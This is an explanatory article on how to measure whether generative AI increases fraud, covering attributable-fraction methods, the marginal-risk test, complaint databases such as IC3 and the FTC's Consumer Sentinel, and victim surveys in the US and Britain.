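# Measuring whether AI increases fraud and other harms, and how much of the harm can be attributed to it

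## What it means to say that AI increases fraud

Fraud is the crime of obtaining money or property by deception. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, came into wide public use after ChatGPT's release in 2022. Offenders have since used it to write scam messages, clone voices and fake video calls. Recorded fraud has risen over the same years. It is hard to measure how much of the rise comes from AI, because nobody can observe the fraud that would have taken place without it. The same problem applies to other crimes in which offenders use AI, such as hacking and making sexual abuse imagery.

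"AI increases fraud" can mean three things: that an offender used AI in a fraud, that the fraud succeeded because of AI, or that AI raised the total amount of fraud. A scammer may use a chatbot to correct the grammar of an email that would have fooled its reader anyway, in which case AI was used but didn't make the fraud succeed. A gang might use a cloned voice to empty a pensioner's account when it would otherwise have stolen as much from someone else with a forged invoice. AI then made that fraud succeed but didn't raise the total.

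Careful writers conflate these claims too. *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* (Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues, 2026) supports its title partly with cases, such as an employee in Hong Kong who wired money after a video call with faked executives. It also cites a survey in which 79 percent of financial institutions reported attempted or actual payments fraud in 2024. The Hong Kong case shows that offenders used AI, and the fraud would quite plausibly have failed without it. The survey figure covers payments fraud of every kind, so it does not show whether AI played any part. The article also links AI to a fall in the share of organisations that recovered at least three quarters of their stolen funds, from 41 percent in 2023 to 22 percent in 2024. Faster payment systems, which the article mentions, could have caused that fall by themselves.

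### Involvement and attribution

Much of the useful vocabulary comes from epidemiologists, who face the same problem with smoking and lung cancer. A fraud is AI-involved if an offender used AI at some point in it, whether or not that changed the outcome. Harm is AI-attributable if it would not have occurred without AI. Judging attribution requires a counterfactual, which here is what would have happened in the same period and place if AI had been unavailable to offenders but still available to banks and email providers. Marginal uplift is the harm that occurs with AI available to offenders minus the harm that would have occurred without it.

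*Graphical comparisons of relative disease burden across multiple risk factors*, a paper on disease statistics, explains the counterfactual as a pair of almost identical universes that differ only in one exposure and its consequences. We can observe only one of them. Every figure for AI-attributable fraud therefore relies on an estimate of how much fraud would have occurred without AI, even if the count of AI-involved fraud is perfect.

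An invented case in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors assign fault, illustrates the difference between AI-involved fraud and AI-attributable loss. A fan of a TikTok influencer makes many fake recordings of her crying that kidnappers have taken her. The words are the same in each, but one recording comes from a generative AI tool and the others from older voice-cloning software. A scammer downloads them and plays one to her husband, who pays $100,000. The police can confirm that the scammer used one of the recordings but not which. If it was the AI recording, the fraud is AI-involved, but it is still hard to call the loss AI-attributable, because the scammer could have used one of the other recordings instead.

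### Four terms that make up total loss

To see where AI could matter, it helps to break the total down:

total loss = offenders × attempts per offender × success rate per attempt × loss per success

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use this breakdown for AI risks in general in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They estimate each term for offenders who make little or no use of AI, then again for offenders who have a model of a given ability. The uplift is the difference between the two products.

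AI could raise the number of offenders by enabling people who lacked the language or technical skill to commit fraud. It could raise the number of attempts per offender by automating the messaging. According to *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026), someone who used to message a handful of people can now oversee dashboards of chatbots messaging far more. More fluent text and voices that victims recognize could raise the success rate. The loss per successful attempt could grow if offenders can take on richer or better-defended targets, as with the faked executives in Hong Kong.

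It is not yet clear which term matters most. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) modelled nine cyberattack scenarios and found uplift from the AI of the time in seven, but no single term accounted for the uplift across the set. The findings rest on estimates rather than observed losses. Nine human experts gave estimates for one scenario, and language models simulating experts produced estimates at scale. The humans disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities of success. Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The model's structure also applies to fraud, as does the warning that the volume terms are the hardest to estimate.

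Displacement is one of several reasons why a rise in one type of fraud may not mean that total fraud has risen. Offenders switch method, target or type of crime, so one count rises while another falls. If a gang moves its staff from phishing emails to cloned-voice calls, reports of voice scams go up, but total loss may hardly change.

Victims are also in limited supply. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied posts up to late 2025 on underground forums where people trade cybercrime methods. Forum members who made money from fake romantic or sexual contact complained that the market was saturated. They thought some of their usual targets had moved to chatbots or to the subscription site OnlyFans, and that wider exposure to generated content had made others suspicious. Some had concluded that real human conversation was now worth more. These are offenders'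 impressions, and the forums reveal little about professional fraud gangs, but it is plausible that scams become less effective as people see more of them, which would limit the growth of fraud.

Offenders then move the money through mule accounts, which are bank accounts used to receive and pass on stolen funds. Hughes and colleagues count cashing out among the dull logistical jobs that limit how far a criminal business can grow. For example, a gang with only enough accounts to move fifty payments a month gains little from persuading a hundred people to pay. The researchers found almost no forum discussion of using AI agents for these logistical jobs.

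Defenders also use AI. Some banks now score transfers for risk before the money leaves, and can pause them. Jagtiani and colleagues partly credit real-time detection and intervention for the 2024 decline in Britain in authorised push payment fraud, in which the victim is tricked into making the transfer. Cases fell by 20 percent, but losses fell by only 2 percent, to just over £450 million. The average loss per case therefore rose by more than a fifth, so two of the four terms moved in opposite directions. Offenders' use of AI may still have increased fraud that year, because the total might have fallen further without it.

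Because the terms multiply, changes in the others can offset a large change in one. In an invented example, 1,000 offenders each make 500 attempts a year, succeed once in 500 attempts and gain $2,000 each time, for a total of $2 million. If AI triples their attempts, but warier targets and quicker banks halve the success rate and cut the average gain to $1,500, the total becomes $2.25 million. Someone counting scam messages would report a rise of 200 percent, although losses rose by only 12.5 percent.

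### The attributable fraction

Epidemiologists usually express attribution as a share. The attributable fraction is the share of all harm that would disappear if the exposure were removed. Mansournia and Altman (2018), in *Population attributable fraction*, write it as (O − E)/O, where O is the observed number of cases and E is the number expected with no exposure. Their example is smoking in England and Wales around 1950. The epidemiologist Richard Doll compared 11,189 lung cancer deaths with an estimated 1,875 that would have occurred if nobody had smoked, which gives an attributable fraction of 83 percent.

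For fraud nobody knows E, so a second form of the same quantity is more useful:

attributable fraction = p × (1 − 1/R)

Here p is the share of successful frauds that involve AI, and R is the number of successful frauds those operations achieve with AI divided by the number they would achieve without it. *Bias assessment and correction for Levin's population attributable fraction* (Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) explains that the formula multiplies the share of cases that were exposed by the proportion of those cases that removing the exposure would prevent.

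Suppose a country has 10,000 successful frauds in a year and 2,000 of them involve AI, so that p is 20 percent.

| R | What the AI-using operations would have achieved without AI | Frauds attributable to AI | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 1.25 | 1,600 | 400 | 4% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10% |

The number of AI-involved cases is the same in all three rows, but the fraction of fraud attributable to AI differs. Under the formula's assumptions, that fraction cannot exceed p, which is 20 percent here, however large R grows. It can be negative if offenders adopt a fashionable tool that works worse than their old one. The fraction is also different from the percentage increase in fraud. In the last row, AI accounts for 10 percent of the 10,000 frauds, but there would have been 9,000 without AI, so AI raised fraud by about 11 percent. The fraction describes the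 cases as a group, and in the middle row no investigator could pick out which 400 of the 2,000 AI-involved cases were the extra ones. It is based on the number of frauds, so calculating a fraction of money lost would require p and R to be measured in money too.

Most published counts of AI fraud are attempts to estimate p. R is much harder to estimate, and simply comparing offenders who use AI with offenders who do not will usually give the wrong value. If the gangs that adopted AI were already the best organised, they would have earned more than the rest without it, and the comparison would wrongly attribute that difference to AI. R also has to be the ratio for the offenders who actually adopted AI. Ferguson and colleagues give a hypothetical medical example in which the average ratio for the whole population yields a fraction of 34.6 percent, while the ratio for the exposed group yields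 the correct 38.5 percent. The same problem arises when an experiment on how much AI helps volunteers write a scam email is used to estimate R for criminal gangs.

Mansournia and Altman list further conditions, including that removing the exposure must leave other risk factors unchanged. This is doubtful if banks bought some of their defences because of AI scams. The formula also covers only complete removal of the exposure. If one company made its chatbot stricter, offenders could still use another company's. Epidemiologists use a separate measure, the generalised impact fraction, for partial changes like this.

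For fraud, the condition most likely to fail is that offenders' use of AI has no effect on frauds committed without AI. Scammers compete for victims, so if gangs using AI defraud people whom others would have defrauded anyway, removing AI would bring back some ordinary fraud, and the formula overstates the attributable share. If AI-written scams take up bank investigators' time and let more ordinary fraud through, the formula understates the attributable share, and p is no longer an upper limit on it.

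### The marginal-risk test

A related way of asking the question comes from the debate over whether companies should let anyone download their models' weights, the numbers that training produces. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that the risk that counts is the risk such a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools, given the defences already in place, so it is not enough to show that the model can help with a crime.

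Their test has six steps. The analyst first identifies the threat and who would carry it out, how much of that harm already exists, and the current defences. The analyst then presents evidence that the model adds to the harm, assesses how easily defences could adapt, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Defences matter because, in phishing for example, a filter can block a suspicious email whether a person or a model wrote it, so better writing does not necessarily lead to more victims.

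When Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found six incomplete. The study of AI-written spear-phishing, which is scam email tailored to its recipient, covered neither existing defences nor evidence of added risk. They did not dismiss the dangers, and they judged the added risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded high-level consensus on judging open models by marginal risk, but according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still fail to measure models systematically against the baselines this requires.

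Whether AI is found to increase fraud depends heavily on the baseline. Compared with the models already available, each new model may add almost nothing, because offenders can get the same help elsewhere. Every model could be found to add almost no fraud even if AI as a whole had increased it a good deal. Marginal uplift, as defined above, must be measured against a world where offenders have no AI.

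In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute graded models' answers to requests for help with romance scams, impersonation of executives and identity theft against what experts thought a web search would yield. About two thirds of the answers were refusals or no better than the search. The test measures the information models provide, which affects how much skill a newcomer needs. It doesn't cover voice cloning or the number of messages AI can produce, where AI may well help fraudsters more.

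### Why the tool is usually invisible

Even p, the easier of the two numbers, is hard to obtain. A victim who gets an email, phone call or video call has to guess whether AI produced it. Much of the use is hidden from the victim, because a model may have translated the script, built the fake website or drafted the replies that a human then sent. The offender knows whether AI was used, but the police rarely catch offenders. Even an arrest may not settle the matter unless investigators recover the offender's devices or accounts and check them for signs of AI use.

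Mai and colleagues note that incident reports rarely specify which AI models offenders used or how existing defences performed, and the marginal-risk test requires both. Most forms for reporting fraud had no field for AI; the FBI's complaint centre first tracked it as a separate descriptor in its report for 2025, according to the trade site PPC Land. A new field helps, but victims often have to guess whether AI was involved. Some will mistake a fluent human caller for AI, while others will never suspect that the messages they received came from a chatbot. These errors bias the count in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

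## Complaint databases and police records

Most published fraud figures come from victims' complaints to police or consumer agencies, or from cases that banks confirm. The agencies collect complaints mainly so that investigators can link cases, freeze stolen money and warn the public. The yearly totals are a by-product, and what they measure depends on who reports, what staff check and how each system counts a loss.

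Suppose a retired teacher in Ohio sees a video of a television presenter recommending an investment platform. She sends the platform $40,000 over eight months, partly by bank transfer and partly in cryptocurrency, and learns that the platform is fake only when she tries to withdraw her profits. Scammers made the video with AI, but she doesn't know that.

### From victim to statistic

A fraud victim may well tell nobody, in which case no database includes her. If she reports the fraud to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), she describes it and her losses on the center's website. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and add a crime type and an adjusted loss. Each complaint gets only one crime type, so a romance scam that ends in a fake investment is counted under only one of the two. If she files twice, both complaints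 may stay in the count, although the FBI removes duplicate losses where it can. Some losses are not counted at all. The ransomware figures, for example, exclude lost business and anything that firms report directly to FBI field offices.

IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025. Reported losses were $20.877 billion, 26 percent more than in 2024. The complaints cover harassment, threats and data breaches as well as fraud. The FBI classes 452,868 of them as cyber-enabled fraud, and these account for 85 percent of the losses.

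A fraud victim can report to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Its database, Consumer Sentinel, combines reports made to the FTC with reports from nearly 180 other sources, including government agencies and companies, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. If a victim complains to two of these organizations, the database may include the same case twice. The FTC does not verify the reports, and some are false. The winter issue of the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026) describes two Texas fraud cases that involved false identity theft reports to the agency.

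IC3 and Consumer Sentinel overlap, so adding their totals would double-count some complaints, and neither covers people who don't report. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2025 that there was no government-wide estimate of scams.

A fraud victim in England, Wales or Northern Ireland would report to Report Fraud, which the City of London Police run. She would probably also call her bank, and the case could then enter a separate set of figures. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) compiles cases from the trade body's member banks and card issuers. It includes a case only if a bank has confirmed the fraud and money was lost. It counts defrauded accounts or cards, so a person who pays from two accounts counts as two cases. Losses are gross, so they include money the bank later returns. Cases enter the figures when the bank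 confirms them, which for investment and romance scams can be years after the first payment.

These rules produce very different totals for crimes that sound the same. Banks recorded £221.5 million of investment scam losses in 2025, across 14,893 cases. Victims reported £879.8 million to the police, in 34,673 reports, according to the City of London Police's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* (2026). The bank figure covers only payments that customers authorised from accounts at contributing firms, while the police figure relies on what victims say they lost. Actual losses could be higher than either figure, since some victims tell neither their bank nor the police.

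### Counts that rise without more crime

The number of recorded frauds is roughly the number of frauds multiplied by the reporting rate, the share that reach the database. If 100,000 frauds take place each year and the reporting rate rises from 10 to 13 percent, recorded frauds increase by 30 percent even though the actual number of frauds hasn't changed.

Consumer Sentinel's count of fraud reports can change when its data sources change. Reports rose from 2.6 million in 2024 to about 3 million in 2025, according to Crowdfund Insider's *US FTC Reports $15.9 Billion in Consumer Fraud Losses in Past Year* (2026), but the FTC also added 70 data sources during 2025. If that number and the reported total of nearly 180 sources count the same thing, more than a third of the sources were new. The new sources included road toll authorities and courts, which pass on reports of scammers who threaten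 people over missed jury duty. By the autumn, the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2025) listed 44 sources for toll scams, covering 34 states. The FTC also lost a long-standing source when the National Center for Disaster Fraud closed.

The new sources probably explain less of the increase in reported losses, which rose from $12.5 billion in the FTC's figures for 2024 to $15.9 billion. Fake toll notices are usually for small sums, and an FTC official told Congress that the increase came partly from a sharp rise in people reporting losses of $100,000 or more. Investment scams accounted for about half of all reported losses, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*.

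Changes in classification can have larger effects. IC3 recorded 2,856 complaints of phishing or spoofing from people aged 60 and over in 2023 and 48,064 in 2025. Much of this seventeenfold increase seems more likely to reflect a change in how IC3 sorted complaints or recorded ages than a real rise in phishing of older Americans.

Totals also change after publication. UK Finance warns that it restates figures when it receives corrections or further information. Jagtiani and colleagues partly credited real-time detection for the 2024 fall in authorised push payment fraud in Britain. But in the series that UK Finance published in 2026, cases fell by only 0.4 percent that year, rather than the 20 percent reported earlier, and losses rose by 5 percent.

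In December 2025 Britain also replaced its Action Fraud reporting service with Report Fraud, a single national entry point for individuals and businesses, according to RegTech Analyst's *City of London Police unveils new Report Fraud gateway*. The City of London Police says the average time to review a report, decide whether to pass it to a local force and update the victim fell from 37 days to five between January and June 2026. People who expect an answer may be more willing to report, so a better service could raise recorded fraud.

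The police acknowledge that fraud reports can rise for reasons other than an increase in fraud. Romance fraud reports rose by 29 percent in 2025, which the force attributed partly to victims' growing awareness and confidence, according to FStech's *Romance fraud victims lost over £102m last year* (2026). Investment fraud reports rose by 31 percent, and one reason given in Police Professional's *Rising cost of investment fraud revealed* (2026) is the point at which victims realise what has happened.

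Even so, these two increases are unlikely to be only artefacts. Banks, which use different forms and confirm each case, recorded 26 percent more investment scams and 22 percent more romance scams in the same year, which a new police website can't explain. Both sources count a fraud when somebody discovers it, so some of the growth may come from frauds committed in earlier years.

The bank data also show a change in the types of fraud. Scams that divert a payment meant for a genuine payee fell from over half of authorised losses in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025, while fake sellers, investments and romances took a larger share. Banks recorded 197 cases in 2025 of criminals impersonating a company's chief executive or another senior official, the fewest in the series, and losses more than halved to £5.6 million. People cite faked video calls most often for this type of fraud. AI may still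 have made the attempts more convincing while better checks stopped them, but these figures don't show a large number of successful ones.

### The FBI's first AI count

IC3 applied its new "AI Related" label to 22,364 complaints in 2025, 2.2 percent of the total. These complaints reported $893 million in losses, 4.3 percent of all reported losses. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the $893 million.

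The FBI defines the label as follows: "Information reported contains a reference to artificial intelligence (AI)." Nobody has to confirm that the offender used AI. The Ohio teacher's complaint would not get the label, because she never suspected the video. Another victim's complaint might get it for describing a fake platform that promised profits from an AI trading program, even if the scammers used no AI. The FBI is looser in its commentary than in its definition, and describes some of the labelled losses as coming from scams "involving AI".

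The share of complaints with the label varies a good deal between crime types.

| Crime type | All complaints | AI-related complaints | Share of complaints | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Employment | 24,688 | 691 | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Confidence/romance | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Extortion | 89,129 | 1,764 | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Tech/customer support | 47,794 | 574 | 1.2% | 0.9% |
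| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Phishing/spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% | 4.3% |

These shares are approximate because the FBI's tables give a crime type for only 13,496 of the AI-related complaints and for about three-quarters of all complaints.

The share of complaints with the AI label is lowest for phishing and for business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to redirect a company's payments. Both rely heavily on written messages, which chatbots can easily produce and which give recipients little reason to suspect AI. The share is highest for investment fraud, where victims see celebrity videos and hear sales talk about AI. This pattern could reflect how offenders use AI, but it could also arise if the label mostly measured how often AI comes to victims' attention. Age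 may also affect whether victims notice AI. About 1.6 percent of complaints from people aged 60 and over carried the label, compared with 2.7 percent from people aged 17 or younger.

The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the overall average of $20,699. Much of that difference comes from the mix of crimes, because investment fraud involves large losses and is over-represented among the AI-related complaints. Within investment fraud the gap is smaller, at about $145,000 against $118,500, and in romance fraud it reverses, to about $30,000 against $40,000. Even a comparison within one type of fraud can mislead about whether AI makes fraud more lucrative, because victims who lose a lot of money have more reason to investigate how the scam worked and to write a detailed complaint.

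### Whether $893 million is a floor

Several commentators treat the FBI's figure as a minimum. SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026) calls it "a floor, not a ceiling". iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* describes the $632 million in investment losses as confirmed AI-assisted fraud, but the label's definition does not support that description.

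The case for treating reported losses as a floor is that many victims never notice AI and many frauds go unreported, both of which are surely true. The FBI compares the $632 million with total investment losses of more than $8 billion, and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. The comparison can't support that conclusion, because the remaining losses would look the same if most of those scammers had not used AI.

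The figure is probably a floor for losses from frauds that involved AI, because the frauds that victims miss or don't report are likely to outweigh the complaints that mention AI by mistake. This is a judgement, as nobody has checked a sample of the complaints against evidence from the offenders. The figure could be too high or too low as a measure of losses attributable to AI. It misses some frauds, but it also includes the full loss from every labelled complaint, even if the same scammer would have taken the same money with an ordinary script and a stolen photograph.

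The FBI could publish the same $893 million whether the loss attributable to AI was much smaller or larger than that, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a fifth of the $893 million comes from complaints that mention AI although the offender did not use it, which leaves about $715 million. Suppose also that AI raised the takings of the operations using it by a quarter, so that a fifth of their takings would disappear without it. The attributable loss is then $143 million, far below the supposed floor. If there were another $5 billion of losses in which offenders used AI and the victims either didn't notice or didn't report the fraud, the same effect per operation would bring the attributable loss to $1.14 billion, which is above the FBI's figure.

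The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, scaled up the FBI's data to account for unreported crime. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) gives the group's estimates as $148.2 billion for all online scams and crimes and $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud. Each is about seven times the corresponding FBI figure, so the group seems to have applied the same multiplier to both. This would be reasonable if victims who mention AI were as likely to report as others and if every loss labelled as AI-enabled really involved AI, but neither is known to be true.

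### Britain's AI count

In Report Fraud's first annual assessment, published in September 2026, victims identified AI as a factor in 956 reports in the financial year 2025/26, up from 193 the year before. The losses in those reports rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. The City of London Police describe AI as supporting existing types of fraud. Investment fraud was again the largest group, and often involved AI-generated videos of public figures endorsing a scheme. Some victims believed that criminals had cloned their voices to get past telephone banking security.

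Reports increased fivefold, but from a very small number. Action Fraud collected all of the first year's reports, while the second year includes about four months of the new service. News coverage and official warnings about AI scams also teach people what to look for, so a victim who would have written "a video" in 2024 may now write "a deepfake". The figures don't distinguish this effect from greater use of AI by criminals.

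The definition of AI-related fraud seems to have a large effect on the figures. At roughly $1.30 to the pound, investment fraud losses reported to IC3 in 2025 were between seven and eight times those reported to the British police, not far from the ratio of the two countries' populations, but AI-related losses were about seventy times as high. American scammers may use AI somewhat more, or American victims may be more likely to spot it, but neither seems enough to explain the gap. The American figure includes any complaint that refers to AI, which is a much easier test to meet than the British one, where the victim has to identify AI as a factor in the fraud.

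### Victims use AI too

Chatbots can also change the complaints themselves. In *The adoption and efficacy of large language models in US consumer financial complaints* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026), Shin, Kim and Shin analysed 1,134,512 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from March 2015 to March 2024. The complaints are about financial companies, on matters such as credit reports and debt collection, and most are not about scammers. But the public submits them through an official form, much as it does fraud reports.

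The researchers ran each complaint through a commercial AI detector and classed it as probably AI-written only if it scored at least 99 percent. Hardly any complaints from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 reached that score, which suggests that false alarms were rare. The share of complaints classed as probably AI-written rose to 9.8 percent by March 2024. A second commercial detector agreed with the first on 94.1 percent of the texts it checked.

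Companies gave relief, such as a refund or a correction, in 49.3 percent of the probably AI-written complaints and 39.9 percent of the probably human ones. People who use chatbots may differ from people who don't, so Shin and colleagues used an instrumental variable analysis, which relies on something that affects whether people use AI but should not otherwise affect the outcome. They chose two features of the complainant's zip code, measured before ChatGPT existed: the share of households with internet access and the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home. They estimated that using AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.9 to 8.9.

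The method fails if either feature influences companies' decisions by some other route. In complaints from before ChatGPT, neither feature predicted relief, which is reassuring but can't rule out a connection that arose later. Three experiments with 1,010 participants support the result. Participants acting as complaint handlers rated how likely they were to offer compensation. Complaints edited by ChatGPT scored 0.17 to 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale than the originals, which contained the same facts.

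For counting fraud, the more important question is whether chatbots lead people to complain who otherwise would not have. The researchers acknowledge that their study can't answer this, but its figures give a rough upper limit for that period. If none of the people behind the 9.8 percent would have complained without AI, the total in March 2024 was about 11 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. The real effect was presumably much smaller, because many of them would have complained anyway. Complaints had also started to rise around January 2022, almost a year before ChatGPT came out. The limit may be higher now that far more people use AI. It also leaves out people whom a chatbot advised to complain but who wrote the complaint without AI.

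A similar effect in fraud reporting would make marginal uplift harder to measure, because marginal uplift concerns only offenders' use of AI. Victims got the same tools at the same time, so a comparison of fraud reports before and after 2022 reflects both groups' use. If chatbots help more victims to report, recorded fraud rises even if offenders gain nothing from AI. A victim who asks a chatbot about a suspicious message may also read that AI could have written it, and include that in the complaint.

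Comparing areas within one database removes the effect of reporting changes that affect every area equally. Researchers have used complaint data this way to study fraud after Apple restricted tracking by iPhone apps. The comparison would not fully remove the effect of AI-assisted complaining, because Shin and colleagues found that it spread first in areas where more residents spoke a language other than English at home, and evened out only by 2024. Before then, a rise in complaints from those areas could have reflected more fraud or only easier reporting.

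## Surveys of victims

A victimization survey gets around the reporting problem by asking the public directly. Researchers draw a random sample of the population, ask each person about crimes they suffered in a set period, usually the past year, and scale the answers up to the whole country. The survey could count the retired teacher in Ohio who lost $40,000 to a fake investment platform even if she had told nobody. A new reporting website, or a chatbot that helps people complain, should make little difference to the result. But the estimate depends on what people know and remember, what they will admit and what they think counts as fraud. The teacher, for example, never suspected that scammers had made the video with AI, so she would tell an interviewer that no AI was involved.

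### The trend in England and Wales

Interviewers for the Crime Survey for England and Wales visit households and ask people aged 16 and over about crimes they experienced in the previous 12 months. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) uses their answers to estimate the number of frauds, which was 4.5 million in the year to June 2026. That is 11 percent more than a year earlier and 34 percent more than in the year to March 2017, when comparable figures begin. The survey leaves out businesses and people who live in care homes, student halls or prisons.

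Fraud did not rise steadily over that period. The estimate was 3.4 million in the year to March 2017 and 3.2 million in the year to March 2024, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. It then rose by 31 percent to 4.2 million the next year, according to ONS. The delay could mean that criminals took a while to adopt AI, but the increase could equally have had causes unrelated to AI.

The survey's design makes it harder to tell when fraud changed. Interviewers stopped visiting homes during the pandemic, so there are no estimates for the years to March 2021 and March 2022, and the period just before ChatGPT is poorly covered. People also report crimes from the 12 months before their interview, so the latest year's estimate covers crimes from July 2024 to May 2026. A sudden change in fraud would therefore look gradual.

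The latest increase came from bank and credit account fraud, which rose by 13 percent to 2.8 million incidents. In these cases, the offender has usually obtained and used the victim's card or account details, and may never have dealt with the victim. All other fraud, including fake investments and advance-fee scams, came to about 1.7 million incidents and changed much less. AI may have helped offenders steal the account details, for example through better phishing, but victims could not tell an interviewer whether it had.

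The headline figure counts incidents, regardless of how much money victims lost. About 1.2 million of the 4.2 million frauds in the year to March 2025 involved no loss, and victims got all their money back in another 2.1 million. A scam that takes somebody's pension counts the same as a fraudulent card payment that the bank refunds the next day. If AI mainly increased the amount lost per successful fraud, this count might not show it.

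The survey is still a useful check on recorded crime. In the year to June 2026, fraud reports passed to the police by UK Finance rose by 79 percent, to around a million. ONS attributes this mainly to more engagement with UK Finance's members. Reports that victims made directly to the police rose by 15 percent, partly because the new reporting system worked better. Judging by the UK Finance figure alone, fraud was growing about seven times as fast as the survey suggests.

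### The American fraud supplement

The US government added questions about fraud to its National Crime Victimization Survey at the end of 2017. *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017* (Morgan, 2021) reported the answers of about 51,200 adults. An estimated 1.25 percent of adults, or three million people, had lost a total of $3.2 billion to fraud in the previous 12 months. These results predate generative AI, but they show how much an estimate depends on the definition of fraud.

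Interviewers first asked questions such as whether the person had paid for products that never arrived. Morgan then applied five definitions of a fraud victim to the same answers. Counting everyone who said yes to any of the first questions gave 3.9 million victims. The strictest definition gave 1.9 million, because for some types of fraud it counted only people who had tried to get their money back and saw no chance of success. The published headline figure of three million counts people who hadn't got their money back.

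The way people take a survey can matter even more. In *Testing Questions to Measure Cybercrimes on Three Supplements*, Cantor, Giambo and colleagues (2026) put the supplement's opening questions to 11,014 members of a web panel that anyone could join. Of these, 36.1 percent said yes to at least one, compared with 1.6 percent of the national sample in 2017. Fraud can't plausibly have become more than twenty times as common. People who join such panels differ from the general public, some may have had older incidents in mind, and no interviewer was there to explain what to leave out. Interviews with some of the participants showed that people had been reporting spam and telemarketing. One person had counted a loan that a friend never repaid, and another, free pet treats that never came.

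### The Gallup survey

Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) is more recent and includes a question about AI. Gallup surveyed 5,173 adults online and by mail in January and February 2026, in partnership with the Stop Scams Alliance. Gallup recruits its panel members at random, which makes the sample much more trustworthy than an opt-in one, although respondents still answered without an interviewer.

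The funders of Gallup's survey include JPMorganChase, AT&T, Meta, the American Bankers Association's foundation, and Feedzai and Netcraft, which sell anti-fraud services. Some of these companies gain if the public worries about scams, and banks and social media firms have an interest in who is blamed for them. Gallup says the conclusions are its own, and it published its main questions and margins of error, so readers can check much of the work.

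Gallup asked respondents whether a scammer had deceived them, or anyone in their household, into losing money or giving access to a financial account during 2025. It told them to leave out identity theft and unauthorised card charges unless someone had personally tricked them. This excludes much of the bank and credit account fraud that dominates the British figures. Gallup then asked only about the household's most costly scam, and dropped cases in which nobody lost money.

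In a Gallup survey, 6 percent of adults said they had personally lost money to a scam in 2025, which corresponds to about 15 million people. Another 4 percent said someone else in their household had. All of Gallup's findings about how scams work come from the 472 respondents who described one. Roughly four in ten of these accounts are second-hand, from someone who lives with the victim.

Half of the scams cost $500 or less, but the average loss was $5,578. Victims reported 79 percent of the scams to at least one organisation, most often their bank. Only 13 percent, or 59 cases, reached the FTC or federal law enforcement. When the victim didn't report the scam to anyone, three quarters of respondents said the victim hadn't expected reporting to get the money back, and 58 percent said the victim wasn't sure where to report it.

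Gallup's figure of 6 percent a year is hard to reconcile with its finding that 24 percent of adults have lost money to a scam at some point in their adult lives. If scammers caught a random 6 percent of adults every year, the lifetime share would reach 24 percent in under five years. Scams may have become much more common recently, some people fall for them repeatedly, and people may have forgotten older scams.

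Misdating could also be part of the explanation. Someone asked about 2025 might mistakenly include a scam from autumn 2024, an error survey researchers call telescoping. The main American crime survey interviews the same households repeatedly, so its staff can check new answers against old ones. Morgan notes that the fraud supplement had no such correction, and a one-off survey like Gallup's has no earlier interview to check against. Both probably count some frauds that happened before the period in question.

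### Why surveys and complaints give different totals

The survey total for 2025 is several times larger than the totals from the complaint databases.

| Source | Cases | Losses | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IC3 | 1.0 million complaints | $20.9 billion | People and businesses; includes threats and data breaches |
| FTC's Consumer Sentinel | About 3 million fraud reports | $15.9 billion | Reports to the FTC and its many contributors |
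| Gallup | About 15 million adults | $68 billion | Adults tricked out of money; one scam per household |

Gallup attributes the gap between its $68 billion and the FTC's total to unreported scams and to differences in the types of scam each source covers. Under-reporting probably explains most of the difference in the number of cases. If 13 percent of 15 million victims reported to a federal agency, the agencies would have received about two million reports, which is the same order of magnitude as the actual number. The figures can't be matched exactly because the databases include duplicates and people who lost nothing, and IC3 also takes complaints from companies.

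The people who reported scams must have lost more on average than other victims, unless Gallup's average is too low. Gallup calculated its total by multiplying the adult population by the share of adults personally scammed and by their average loss, $4,371. If the two million people who reported had lost that much on average, their losses would add up to about $8.6 billion. The losses reported to the FTC were nearly twice that, and those reported to IC3 were well over twice.

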